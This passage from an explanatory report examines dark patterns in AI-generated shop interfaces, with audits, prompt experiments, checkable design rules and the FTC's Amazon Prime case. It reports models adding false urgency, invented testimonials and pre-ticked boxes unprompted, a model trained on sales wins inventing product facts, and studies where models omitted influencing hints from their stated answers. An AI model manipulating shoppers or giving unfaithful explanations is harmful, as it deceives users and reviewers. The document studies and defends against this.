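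The 55.8 percent rate was measured with one labelling handbook, on static parts of a shop, with instructions that encouraged the models to invent content. Under other conditions, the rate could be higher or lower. Chen and colleagues have published the labelled components, so a team that disagrees with the labels for colour can remove them and count again.

### Comparison with shops that people designed

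Chen and colleagues compared their results with the 2019 crawl of shopping sites by Mathur and colleagues, and concluded that models rely on visual steering and forced steps much more than human designers do. Interface interference made up 63.2 percent of the dark patterns in the generated components and 5.6 percent of those in the crawl. Forced action made up 15.3 percent and 0.3 percent, respectively.

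The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the gap in interface interference reflects what each method could detect. An automated crawl picks up wording such as "Only 2 left" far more easily than a button colour chosen to create urgency. The annotators of the generated components had both the picture and the model's explanation of its choices, which a finished website doesn't include. They could also notice when something was missing, which is very difficult to automate.

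The figures are also shares of a total, so finding many colour choices reduces the share of everything else. Leaving out the colour and missing-information labels lowers interface interference from 63 to 46 percent of the generated total and raises social engineering from 14 to 21 percent. Social engineering is still far below its 91 percent share in the crawl, so the disputed labels explain only part of the difference.

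Page size probably explains more of it. Chen and colleagues cite the shoe-shop study as another in which interface interference was the most common category, but in that study Krauß and colleagues recorded 55 instances of social engineering and 36 of interface interference across the first and final pages. Given a whole page to fill, ChatGPT added the testimonials, stock warnings and time limits typical of human-made shops.

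The audits show that models produce dark patterns unprompted, but not that they do so more often than the people they might replace. The 55.8 percent figure is for single components that people labelled by hand, while the crawl's 11.1 percent is a minimum for entire websites, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that models are five times as manipulative as people. A fair test would give the same brief to human designers and to models, and have annotators label the results without knowing who had made them, which neither audit did.

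### Sales copy trained to win

Both audits tested models as their developers had released them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to sales copy when its success with customers is used to train the model, not just to choose between finished versions.

The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 1,024 electronics products listed on Amazon, a model read the real product description and wrote competing sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who each gave their thoughts on the pitches and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model further with one of two methods. The first trained it on the winning pitches. The second also trained it to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch.

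For the test, the trained models wrote pitches for 1,024 other products. GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product description and flagged misrepresentation, and human evaluators checked the accuracy of this method.

| Model | Training | Pitches flagged as misrepresentation | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 2.28% | – |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 2.41% | 56.3% |
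| Llama | Winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 2.60% | 55.9% |
| Qwen | None | 0.91% | – |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 1.43% | 50.1% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 1.27% | 50.5% |

One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's copy did not include the case's material. After training on winning pitches, the copy referred to "high-quality materials", and after the fuller training it described "soft and flexible silicone". Silicone was not in the product description. The sentence looks ordinary, so a reviewer would catch this only by comparing the copy with the description.

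El and Zou summarise the sales experiment as a 6.3 percent increase in sales accompanied by a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both numbers are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. After learning from winning pitches, the model had a win rate 6.3 percentage points above an even split, and misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. The 14 percent rise came from the fuller training, which produced a slightly smaller gain in win rate.

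The rise in misrepresentation is also small in absolute terms, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches. On a test of 1,024 products, that is roughly 27 flagged pitches instead of 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The increase across all four combinations of model and method is more persuasive, but these results aren't independent, because the two methods share a baseline for each model.

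Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than Llama's, but Qwen's win rate barely changed, so the results don't fit a simple trade of honesty for sales. In a parallel experiment with social media posts, disinformation nearly tripled for Qwen but fell for Llama by about a quarter or less, depending on the method.

El and Zou also asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), so the gain was not limited to simulated customers. But GPT-4o had flagged fewer than 3 percent of that model's pitches, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than detectable false claims. The participants never received a product, whereas real buyers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. A shop that counts returns as well as sales would reward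 misleading copy less.

Rewarding a model only for copy that sells can make it somewhat less accurate, even when its instructions tell it to stay truthful, as they did in this experiment. It is still unclear how much less accurate a large commercial model would become, or what happens when a shop picks the best-selling version without retraining the model.

### Newer models and website builders

Every model in these studies dates from 2025 or earlier. Newer models could be better, if developers have trained them to avoid dark patterns, or worse, if they have become more skilled at whatever raises sales. Searches of the research literature found no completed replication on models released in 2026, so the 55.8 percent figure may not apply to current models.

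There is a similar gap for website builders, which turn a short description into a working site. Lin proposes to audit three tools: Cursor, which writes code inside an existing project; v0, which generates visual components; and Framer AI, which builds complete pages and navigation for beginners. Each tool would produce 50 designs for each of four kinds of prompt, 600 in total. The prompts are neutral, business-oriented, creative, or openly manipulative, such as a request for a cancellation flow that is as hard as possible to complete. The proposal contains no results, and no completed audit of such builders has turned up.

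Results for a bare model may not carry over to a builder, because the company behind it can add its own templates and hidden instructions. A builder also produces whole flows, so an auditor could compare how many steps it takes to join and to leave, which was impossible with single components.

Until someone publishes such an audit, a team can measure its own rate by running its usual prompts several times and labelling the results. Chen and colleagues made six versions of each component because earlier work suggested that six would reveal most types of dark pattern, but estimating how often they occur takes many more versions. If a team checks 20 generated sign-up forms and finds no dark patterns, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 percent.

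## Experiments on forbidding patterns in the prompt

A team that finds dark patterns in its generated screens can start by telling the model to leave them out. A list of prohibited patterns is easy to add to the prompt and takes effect before anyone has to review a screen. Experiments suggest that such instructions help somewhat, but none has eliminated dark patterns and some have caused new faults.

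### Three instructions for a web shop

After their audit, Chen and colleagues ran a second study of ways to reduce the rate of dark patterns. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which had produced the most and the fewest components with dark patterns, and six of the original 15 component types: deal banners, membership sign-ups, featured products, user ratings, order tracking and search panels. Each model made each component six times under each new instruction, for 72 components per instruction.

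The shortest instruction was one line, "avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns". Another defined deception in six rules that paraphrased the Gray ontology. The model was not to hide or delay important information, make an interaction harder than it needs to be, dissuade users from something they want to do, use the interface to favour some actions over others, force users to take extra steps or disclose personal data unnecessarily, or exploit people's biases and their wish to conform.

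The longest instruction had twelve rules from a framework of human values by the design researchers Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, and didn't mention deception. The rules included protecting users' welfare and privacy, ensuring informed consent, supporting autonomy and helping users "feel calm and in control".

| Instruction | Components with a dark pattern (of 72) | Share | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 36) | DeepSeek-V3 (of 36) | Total dark patterns |
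|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39 | 54.2% | 22 | 17 | 69 |
| Usability goals | 41 | 56.9% | 19 | 22 | 73 |
| One-line ban | 35 | 48.6% | 17 | 18 | 57 |
| Six rules on deception | 33 | 45.8% | 16 | 17 | 44 |
| Twelve human values | 28 | 38.9% | 11 | 17 | 45 |

All three new instructions had lower rates than the baseline, but the overall test across the five conditions was not significant (p = 0.21). If the instructions had no effect, differences this large would appear about one time in five.

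The result for the human values is uncertain. The rate fell from 39 of 72 to 28 of 72, or by 15.3 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, is the square root of (0.542 × 0.458 ÷ 72) + (0.389 × 0.611 ÷ 72), or about 8.2 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 31. The values may therefore have fixed more than half of the affected components, or none of them. An experiment would need roughly 160 components per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 15 points.

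The whole fall came from Gemini, whose count dropped from 22 to 11, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed at 17. Gemini's fall of 31 points has an interval from about 9 to 52, so the values probably helped that model. But part of the fall may come from the study's design. Chen and colleagues picked Gemini because its rate had been the highest, then reused its output from the first study as the baseline. A model picked for a high score will tend to score a little lower next time, even with the same prompt. A team should therefore test an instruction on the model it uses.

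### Which patterns the instructions reduced

Chen and colleagues recommend the human values instruction as the most effective approach. The case for choosing it over the six rules is weak, because the two instructions left almost the same number of dark patterns, 45 and 44. The values instruction did leave more components with no dark patterns.

Most of the reduction was in interface interference, which fell from 43 instances at baseline to 24 under the six rules and 26 under the values. Forced action fell from 15 to 6 under both. Social engineering didn't fall, with 11 instances at baseline and 11 or 12 under each new instruction, even though one of the six rules explicitly forbade exploiting biases. The numbers are small, but this category includes false urgency and invented testimonials, which are a particular concern for a shop.

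The fall in interface interference may also be smaller than it looks, because the colour labels depended on the model's stated reasons. A model told to avoid manipulation might keep a red button and give a different reason for it.

Some changes went beyond the explanations. The rule about keeping users calm led to neutral colours and less cluttered layouts. The rule about informed consent led a model to put "View Details" on a product card instead of "Buy Now". It's debatable whether the new label helps anyone, since it adds a click for shoppers who are ready to buy.

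### Asking a model to repair a page

Another option is to generate the page first and then ask a model to remove any dark patterns. Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, using GPT-4o on 26 web pages they had built themselves. Most of the pages contained dark patterns such as countdown timers, shaming buttons and confusingly worded checkboxes. A few were fair, and the model should have left them alone.

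The researchers gave GPT-4o the code of each page with the request "Make that less manipulative". They fed the result back with the same request for ten rounds, and ran this sequence five times per page. Results were best after three rounds, when GPT-4o had removed the manipulation fully in 45 percent of cases and partly in another 24 percent, but had broken the page in 16 percent.

Some of the new faults were themselves dark patterns. GPT-4o often removed the shaming words from a refusal button and then greyed the button out, so it looked unavailable. It reversed the meaning of one checkbox, which would have led users to choose the opposite of what they wanted. It also invented a subscription that customers could cancel at any time, changed a product's size from XXL to XL, and deleted buttons as too pushy.

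Schäfer and colleagues then wrote twelve rules to prevent these errors. For example, GPT-4o was not allowed to add information, change a number or make a working button look inactive, and it had to give two buttons of equal standing the same design. They put the rules in the first request and used the short request for later rounds. After three rounds, GPT-4o had removed the manipulation fully in 72 percent of cases and partly in 19 percent, and had broken the page in 3 percent. It still added the "cancel anytime" promise to two designs, and in one case it reversed a checkbox and never corrected it.

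The improvement would probably be smaller on other pages, because the researchers derived the rules from errors on the same 26 pages. Two researchers agreed on every rating for the short request, but only one rated the results of the longer prompt. The pages also covered only interface interference and social engineering. The researchers left out problems such as forced registration, which often can't be fixed by rewriting the code that a browser receives.

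With the longer prompt, GPT-4o usually removed limited-time messages and claims of high demand within two rounds. In the Chen experiment, by contrast, instructions given before generation had no effect on social engineering. The two experiments used different models and pages, so the contrast may not mean much. But deleting a countdown already on the page may be easier for a model than designing a sales banner without one.

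A repair request can also damage a page that had nothing wrong with it. With the short request, GPT-4o made fair pages worse in 56 percent of cases after three rounds, but with the twelve rules it did so only once. A team that uses a repair step should compare the code before and after, and check every fact that changed.

### Accessibility instructions for current coding agents

Many teams now use newer models through coding agents, programs that write, run and revise code with little supervision. The closest test of current agents concerns accessibility, or how well people with disabilities can use a site. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had three agents build 90 complete websites with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5. The briefs were for a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal. None of the sites was fully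 accessible, and all had text with too little contrast against its background.

The researchers then reran each of 24 combinations of project, agent and model with two different "skills". A skill is an instruction file, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent loads when a task matches the file's description. One skill gave general guidance on checking accessibility. The other dealt only with colour contrast and came with three scripts that measure it.

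| Skill | Accessibility score (of 100) | Elements failing on contrast | Functional score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.06 | 12.53% | 97.44 |
| General accessibility | 92.13 | 4.60% | 78.43 |
| Contrast, with scripts | 92.56 | 3.98% | 94.27 |

Both skills improved accessibility by about four points, and neither produced a site without faults. The general skill also lowered functional correctness, the share of tests in which the site did what the brief required, by 19 points. The meal planner had the largest drop, from 93 to 62.5. The contrast skill lowered functional correctness by only about 3 points.

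Huq and colleagues did not establish why the general skill did more damage, but the logs show that the agents worked differently with each skill. With the general skill, the agents mentioned accessibility in every run whose reasoning the researchers could read, but they checked it in only 11 of 24 runs. With the contrast skill, they checked it in 19 of 24, mostly by running the scripts. They never checked it without a skill. Agents seem more likely to carry out a check if the instruction comes with the means to do it.

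Some repairs created new barriers, much as GPT-4o's greyed-out buttons had. Agents added longer button descriptions for blind users' screen readers, but the descriptions no longer matched the visible words, which makes a site harder to use for people who operate it by speaking the words they see.

Like dark patterns, these faults appear without anyone asking for them, and a team can address them through a file that the agent reads. Fixing either kind of fault can also break something else, so the team needs to rerun its ordinary functional tests after adding a specification.

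Dark patterns are harder to test for than accessibility problems. Accessibility has a published international standard with exact thresholds for contrast and other features, and free software can test many of them, but no script can determine from a page's code whether a testimonial is real. False urgency may also raise a shop's sales, which poor contrast does not, so a ban on dark patterns can conflict with the rest of the prompt, which an accessibility rule seldom does. Banning dark patterns might cause a smaller loss of function than requiring accessibility, since following the ban often means leaving something out, but nobody has measured this.

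Random variation also makes small trials misleading. When the researchers ran identical configurations three times, the best and worst accessibility scores differed by 6.6 points on average, which is more than the improvement from either skill. A good result on one screen is therefore very little evidence that a team's specification works.

### What developers say their models should do

Model developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and these may already address manipulation. In the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to not allowing its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026. They list changes on other subjects, such as how models should relate to teenagers, and mention some unspecified small edits.

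The sentence reads more like a ban on propaganda campaigns, although a misleading checkout page that reaches a million shoppers could count as manipulation at scale. The sentence also doesn't help anyone decide when a sales banner becomes manipulative.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives more attention to people outside the conversation. In it, Askell and Carlsmith rank ethical behaviour above helpfulness and ask Claude models to avoid "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive" actions. They also distinguish people whose instructions Claude should follow, such as a business that uses it, from people whose interests it should consider, such as third parties. A shopper who will see the finished page seems to be a third party, so Claude would have to consider the shopper's interests as well as the shop's wish for more sales. These principles clearly count against an invented testimonial, but they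 are less help with a cancellation page that is true yet one-sided.

Both documents describe what the developers want, but Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always behave accordingly, so a team still has to inspect the output.

Anthropic mostly prefers good judgement to fixed rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. But it grants that clear rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify. Those advantages matter a great deal to a reviewer who has to approve a screen.

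### From "no false urgency" to a rule that someone can check

"No false urgency" is a poor rule because the model has to decide what is false without access to the facts. Two reviewers could also disagree about whether "Hurry, sale ends soon" breaks it. A team can make the rule checkable by working through four questions.

1. **What does it look like on the screen?** Urgency usually appears as a deadline, a countdown, a low-stock message or a claim about demand.
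2. **What would make it true?** A deadline is true if the offer really ends then, and a stock message is true if it matches the number of items left.
3. **Where is that fact recorded?** Suppose the shop keeps the end of each offer in a field called `offer_end` and the number of items in `stock_count`.
4. **What should the model do if the fact is missing?** It should leave the message out.

For deadlines, the rule then becomes: "Show a deadline or countdown only if `offer_end` contains a date and time. Print that date and time next to it. If the field is empty, show neither." A reviewer can empty the field to see whether the deadline and countdown disappear, then restore it and reload the page to see whether the countdown still ends at the same time.

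A screen with false urgency would still pass the rule if a marketing department moved `offer_end` forward every night. Someone therefore also has to check the field's past values and confirm that the price went up when the last offer ended.

The same method produces rules for the other common faults. Nobody has tested this set, so a team should treat it as a first draft.

| Subject | Rule for the model | How to check it |
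|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Show a deadline or countdown only if `offer_end` has a value, and print the date and time. | Empty the field, then restore it and reload the page. |
| Stock and demand | Show a stock or demand message only with a current number from the shop's records. | Change the number in a test copy and see whether the message follows. |
| Reviews | Use only reviews from the supplied file, and show the number of reviews beside every average rating. | Match each review to its record and recount the ratings. |
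| Claims and prices | State only product facts, earlier prices, guarantees and sales figures that appear in the supplied fact sheet. | Compare the copy with the fact sheet line by line. |
| Accepting and declining | Give both buttons the same size, font and contrast. The refusal names the action and nothing else, as in "No thanks". | Compare the style values in the code and read the label aloud. |
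| Defaults | Leave every optional extra, subscription and consent box unselected. Add nothing to the cart without a click. | Open the page in a fresh browser session and go to checkout. |
| Ways out | Put a close button on every window and a remove button on every cart item. Leaving a membership takes no more screens than joining. | Try each button and count the screens in both directions. |
| Personal data | Ask only for the approved fields, and explain beside the form what the shop does with them. | Compare the form with the approved list and read the explanation. |

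A sentence such as "Join thousands of happy customers" would break the rule on claims unless the fact sheet included a customer count. The rule on reviews covers the missing review counts that Chen and colleagues found in product lists. The rule on buttons applies only to a pair used to accept or decline the same offer, so a shop can still make "Add to cart" more prominent than "Save for later".

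A specification should also tell the model to write a conspicuous marker, such as "REVIEWS MISSING", wherever it lacks a fact, rather than ruling out placeholder text as the Chen prompts did. A simple search can then find any page that still contains a marker, so that it can be held back from release.

The rules belong in the project's instruction file, so that nobody has to remember to paste them into a prompt. If software can check a rule, such as one on button sizes, preselected boxes or leftover markers, the team should add a script and tell the agent to run it. The accessibility results suggest that agents run more checks when they have scripts, and that narrow instructions do less harm to the rest of the site than broad ones. Adding eight rules at once may therefore break more than adding two or three, so it makes sense to add them gradually and rerun the functional tests each time.

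### When a business goal conflicts with a rule

Business goals in a prompt made dark patterns more common in the audit. Chen and colleagues tested goals and bans only in separate prompts, so it is unclear whether a ban would work in a prompt that also states a business goal. Real prompts will often contain both, for instance when a manager wants more newsletter subscribers and the specification forbids a preselected sign-up box.

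The specification should give rules priority over goals: "If you cannot meet a goal without breaking a rule, follow the rule and report the conflict." Without this line, the model's output may favour either "Maximize newsletter sign-ups" or "Leave every box unselected", and the team may not notice which. The line doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule, but it makes a failure easy to recognise.

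Rewriting the goal also helps, because "maximize" leaves the choice of method to the model. The manager could ask for "more newsletter sign-ups, by telling shoppers what the newsletter contains and how often it arrives". This still serves the business and directs the model towards a method that the rules allow. Similarly, instead of asking for more completed orders, the manager could ask the model to show delivery costs on the product page and remove unnecessary checkout steps.

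Rewriting won't resolve every conflict. Suppose marketing wants a countdown for a sale with no end date. The shop can set an end date and raise the price on that date, or it can drop the countdown and perhaps sell less. A person should make that decision, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the sale.

If people keep asking for the same exception, the rule may be wrong. For example, a shop that sells concert tickets may need to hold seats for ten minutes while a customer pays, and a countdown is the fairest way to show the time left. The deadline rule would forbid the countdown because `offer_end` is empty. The team should then permit a second source for the deadline, such as the reservation's expiry time, and check that the seats actually go back on sale.

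## Explanations and records: finding evidence of intent

A screen that breaks no written rule may still be designed to pressure people. To find out why it looks the way it does, a reviewer can read the model's explanation and the company's records of how staff requested, changed and approved it.

### Three questions for the model

Chen and colleagues decided to ask models for a design rationale only after their annotators had labelled 30 components and found that appearance alone could not settle some disagreements. The researchers added three questions to the models' instructions, about a component's appearance, its trigger and the possible interactions, and regenerated 15 components that needed more context. They worded the questions conversationally, as if a colleague were asking a designer to explain a draft, because they wanted the models to justify their choices.

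Asking what makes a component appear was especially useful for finding forced action, such as the membership form that interrupted a purchase and had no close button. Other forms were designed to open after a visitor had browsed for a set time, and the models listed no way to dismiss them among the possible interactions. The annotators recorded 109 cases of forced registration or sign-in.

The answers about appearance showed commercial aims. Models often justified a bright button as encouraging a "beneficial action", and that action usually benefited the shop.

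The models had the questions before they wrote any code, so the questions may also have influenced the designs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that forced registration and persuasive colours may have emerged because they asked for reasons and triggers. A model that had designed an ordinary sign-up page might invent a pop-up to answer "What triggers the appearance of this component?", because the wording implies that there is a trigger.

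A team can ask the model for its rationale after receiving the code, so that the questions can't affect the design. It can also ask whether the form is a separate page or a window before asking what opens it. The model's explanation may still be fabricated.

### What ChatGPT explained without being asked

In the shoe-shop study, ChatGPT usually gave reasons alongside its code without participants having to ask. Krauß and colleagues analysed the replies that came with the 20 final pages. They recorded 18 uses of attention-seeking design, 18 of incentives such as discounts, 16 of social proof (evidence that other people approve of a product) and 15 of time pressure. Every reply combined at least three methods of persuasion, and the average was six.

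Some replies were blunt, such as one that referred to "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". After one participant complained about poor sales, ChatGPT made the competing shoes smaller and explained that this would make them less prominent.

ChatGPT gave no warning in 16 of the 20 sessions, and the researchers counted only one of the other four as containing a real, if weak, disclaimer. In that session, ChatGPT suggested pre-ticking the newsletter box but advised handling this carefully "to avoid negative reactions". It was warning that customers might object, rather than that they hadn't agreed to the newsletter. Another reply proposed loyalty points "even if imaginary for now".

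When the researchers replayed five of the sessions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one reply raised legal and ethical concerns, but the page it came with still had five dark patterns. Claude called the methods "aggressive tactics". A warning therefore doesn't mean that the code is free of dark patterns.

A reviewer could have found many of these faults by searching the chats for words such as "urgency", "hesitation" and "fear of missing out". This takes minutes, but it works only when the model describes its methods openly.

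### Whether explanations give the real reason

A model may give a plausible reason for a design it would have made anyway, or leave out something that influenced it. These failures are hard to test for on web pages because nobody knows the true reason for a button's colour. Researchers instead use exam questions, where they can add something that influences the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

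Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions that came with misleading hints. There were six kinds of hints, including appeals to a professor's authority and improperly obtained information. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so Young could examine the working and the answer separately.

In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint recommended. Young searched these responses for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

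| Where the words appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Working and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Working only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found no sign of the hint in 67 percent of these responses, compared with about 12 percent for someone who also read the working. A design rationale is normally part of the answer, so a reviewer who relies on it alone could miss evidence in the same way. This is a good reason to keep the working whenever a tool displays it.

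The models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its workings but in none of its 819 answers, whereas Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in the working in about 20 percent of cases. The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged the professor in both places in 59 percent of cases, but when the hint involved improperly obtained information, 63 percent of responses mentioned it only in the working. Models might similarly omit from a rationale that a button relies on guilt, but tests using exam questions can't establish that.

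The exact percentages are uncertain. Young's keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear without referring to the hint, and a keyword search also misses paraphrases. Some of the 10,506 answers may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. The results also depend on the measuring method. In Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), the overall rate at which models acknowledged hints was 69.7 percent with one automated judge and 82.6 percent with another.

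But the basic finding is not new. Young cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 also often failed to mention hints that had influenced them, disclosing some hints as little as 25 percent of the time. Young also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who examined models' internal activity and found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it. A rationale that a model writes after the code could likewise fail to reflect the reasons for the design.

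*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every omission as a false explanation. It argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint it was given, and that a model can mention a hint that had no effect. The objection is reasonable, since "The button is large so that people can find it" may be true even if a sales target also played a part. But because a true explanation can leave things out, a reviewer who wants to rule out the sales target needs a complete one.

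An incriminating rationale is more useful to a reviewer than an innocent one. Suppose a model writes that a countdown will make shoppers decide before they compare prices. The reviewer now has a specific effect to test, and a company that releases the page anyway can't easily claim that nobody had thought of it. The rationale doesn't prove that the countdown misleads anyone, or that the model added it for the stated reason, since the model may be repeating common marketing advice.

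If the model writes that a countdown "keeps shoppers informed", the reviewer learns only that an acceptable reason for it exists. The countdown may still be fake, so someone has to check when the offer ends.

Claims about behaviour are easier to verify than claims about motives. If the rationale describes a window that opens after two minutes and closes with a button, a reviewer can test that description by waiting two minutes and clicking the button.

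### Generating the screen with and without the goal

A team can test whether a business goal changes a screen by generating the screen many times with the goal and many times without it, then comparing the results. The test doesn't rely on anything the model writes about the goal's effect. It is a small version of the comparison in the Chen audit.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the model version, the settings and the project's instruction file. Each attempt needs a new session, because earlier requests can affect later ones. Someone should then remove the labels and shuffle the screens, so that reviewers don't know which ones were generated with the goal.

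Deleting the goal also shortens the prompt, which might change the output. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by writing their business rules and usability rules in a similar length and style. A team could add a set of screens generated with "Reduce cancellations" changed to "Help members finish what they came to do". If the dark patterns appear only with the business wording, prompt length is not the cause.

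In an invented example, a shop generates its cancellation page 20 times with the instruction "Reduce cancellations" and 20 times without it. Reviewers look for three features they chose in advance.

| Feature (invented figures) | With the goal | Without the goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep my membership" is larger than "Continue to cancel" | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 | +50 points |
| The page lists the benefits that members lose | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | +10 points |
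| The page does not say when the membership ends | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | –5 points |

The 95 percent interval for the difference in how often buttons were unequal runs from about 23 to 77 percentage points, so the goal very probably made unequal buttons more common. The team should rewrite the goal or add a rule on button size, even if every rationale attributed the larger button to "visual clarity".

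The goal may have had no effect on the list of lost benefits, since the interval runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 35. The model seems to produce the list by default. The missing end date is also common in both groups, so removing the goal wouldn't fix it. The comparison can identify what causes a feature, but a feature that appears regardless of the goal can still mislead members, so the comparison can't show that a page is safe to release.

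Small trials are unreliable, and comparing one page made with the goal to one made without it shows almost nothing. If the shop had made only six pages with the goal and six without, and found unequal buttons on four of the first group and one of the second, the difference would still be 50 points. But a gap at least that large would occur about one time in four even if the goal had no effect.

The test also can't remove a goal implied by the task. A request for a shop's cancellation page may lead a model to write as if the shop wants to keep its members, even if the prompt doesn't mention that goal. The test measures only the effect of an instruction, so to find out what the company wanted, an investigator has to look at what its staff wrote and decided.

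### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC's case against Amazon shows how much such records can contain. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and had made it hard to cancel.

Amazon introduced the disputed Prime cancellation process in 2016 and kept it until April 2023, according to Courthouse News. Amazon called it "Iliad" internally, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Members first had to find a button labelled "End Membership", which only opened the cancellation process. They then went through advertising for Prime, offers to change how they paid, discounts and a summary of the services they had used, according to ClassAction.org's *FTC Slams Amazon with Lawsuit Over Prime Subscriptions*.

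Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reported that the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the process for cancelling Prime, compared with one or two clicks to join. Vice also cited internal documents, obtained by Insider, which indicated that cancellations fell by 14 percent after Amazon introduced this process, called Iliad. The fall alone wouldn't show whether members had changed their minds about cancelling or given up trying.

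An outsider could have counted the clicks, but not learned what Amazon's managers knew. For that, the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) relied on internal documents. It alleged the following sequence:

- **2018:** A senior executive, Neil Lindsay, ordered a detailed study of unintended sign-ups and then declined to make changes that would have prevented them.
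- **2019:** A memo listed "customers sign up without knowing they did" as a customer problem. At a meeting in June, another executive told staff not to address it unless they could maintain subscription numbers.
- **2020:** Designers and researchers drafted a memo about techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". In December, executives reversed changes that would have helped to prevent unintended sign-ups.

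The FTC also alleged that employees had developed simpler versions of Iliad, which the executives did not adopt. In one internal memo, a clearer sign-up process was rejected because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. If the allegations are accurate, the company turned down clearer designs because it expected them to hurt its business, which is much stronger evidence of intent than a confusing page.

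However, a complaint is one side's account, and the FTC chose which sentences to quote. Amazon denied the claims. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reported that the parties settled on 25 September 2025, two days after opening arguments, with no admission of guilt. The trial therefore never reached a verdict on what the documents meant. Smith's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (2025) reported that Amazon maintained it and its executives had "always followed the law".

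The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) records a finding the judge made eight days before the settlement, that Amazon broke the law by collecting customers' billing information before disclosing all the important terms of Prime. A reviewer could establish that from the order of the screens, without any internal documents.

Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and to provide $1.5 billion for refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million consumers had been affected. The order also requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, with no label like "no thanks, I don't want free shipping". Sign-up pages must show the price and state that the membership renews. Cancelling must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming, and members must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join.

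People who had joined Prime through one of the disputed sign-up pages qualified for an automatic refund of up to $51 if usage records showed they had used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. Low use doesn't prove that someone joined by accident, but it is a practical clue that a company could look for in its own data long before a regulator does.

### Prompt logs as evidence

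If a company uses AI to generate its screens, much of the kind of information that Amazon's staff put in memos may instead appear in prompts and chat histories, so a useful log includes more than the final prompt.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Prompts and instruction files, with dates and the model version | What the company asked for |
| The model's full replies, including rationales and warnings | Who proposed a design, and what staff could have known about it |
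| Revision requests and rejected drafts | What staff changed after seeing an alternative |
| Test results, including unfavourable ones | What the company knew about the effect on users |
| The release decision, with a name and a reason | Who accepted the design, and why |

The complete chats from the shoe-shop study show why the replies matter. One participant asked how to get more newsletter sign-ups, and ChatGPT proposed the pre-ticked box. An investigator who saw only the finished page might assume that the participant had requested the box. Nobody could tell from the prompt alone that ChatGPT had also advised caution.

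Revision requests can be better evidence of intent than the original prompt. Suppose a model's first cancellation page has two equally prominent buttons, and a manager replies, "Make the cancel button less noticeable." The manager has seen a fair version and asked for a worse one. If the first draft already had unequal buttons and nobody commented on them, the design is more likely a sign of carelessness.

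An innocent-looking log, like an innocent-looking rationale, doesn't rule out manipulation. The prompts in the shoe-shop study were neutrally worded, yet every final page contained a dark pattern. Staff can also discuss their real aims in a meeting and leave them out of the prompts. Test results are harder to explain away. If a company tested two pages, learned that many members misunderstood one of them and released that one because it kept more members, a neutrally worded prompt is little defence.

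A company that keeps no records because it thinks that is safer can't show that a fault was accidental or that it acted promptly, and the proposed EU rules would allow a court or regulator to hold missing evidence against it. The most damaging documents in the Amazon complaint described problems that managers allegedly knew about and chose not to fix. A log that records a misleading button on Monday and its removal on Wednesday would support the company's account, but the same log would be evidence against the company if the button were still there a year later.

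## Human review: experiments and company practice

Logs and explanations help only if somebody reads them and acts on them. A reviewer has to notice a manipulative design, consider it a problem and have enough authority to stop the release. Research shows that people who build and label interfaces often miss such designs or see nothing wrong with them, and company records show what can happen when someone objects.

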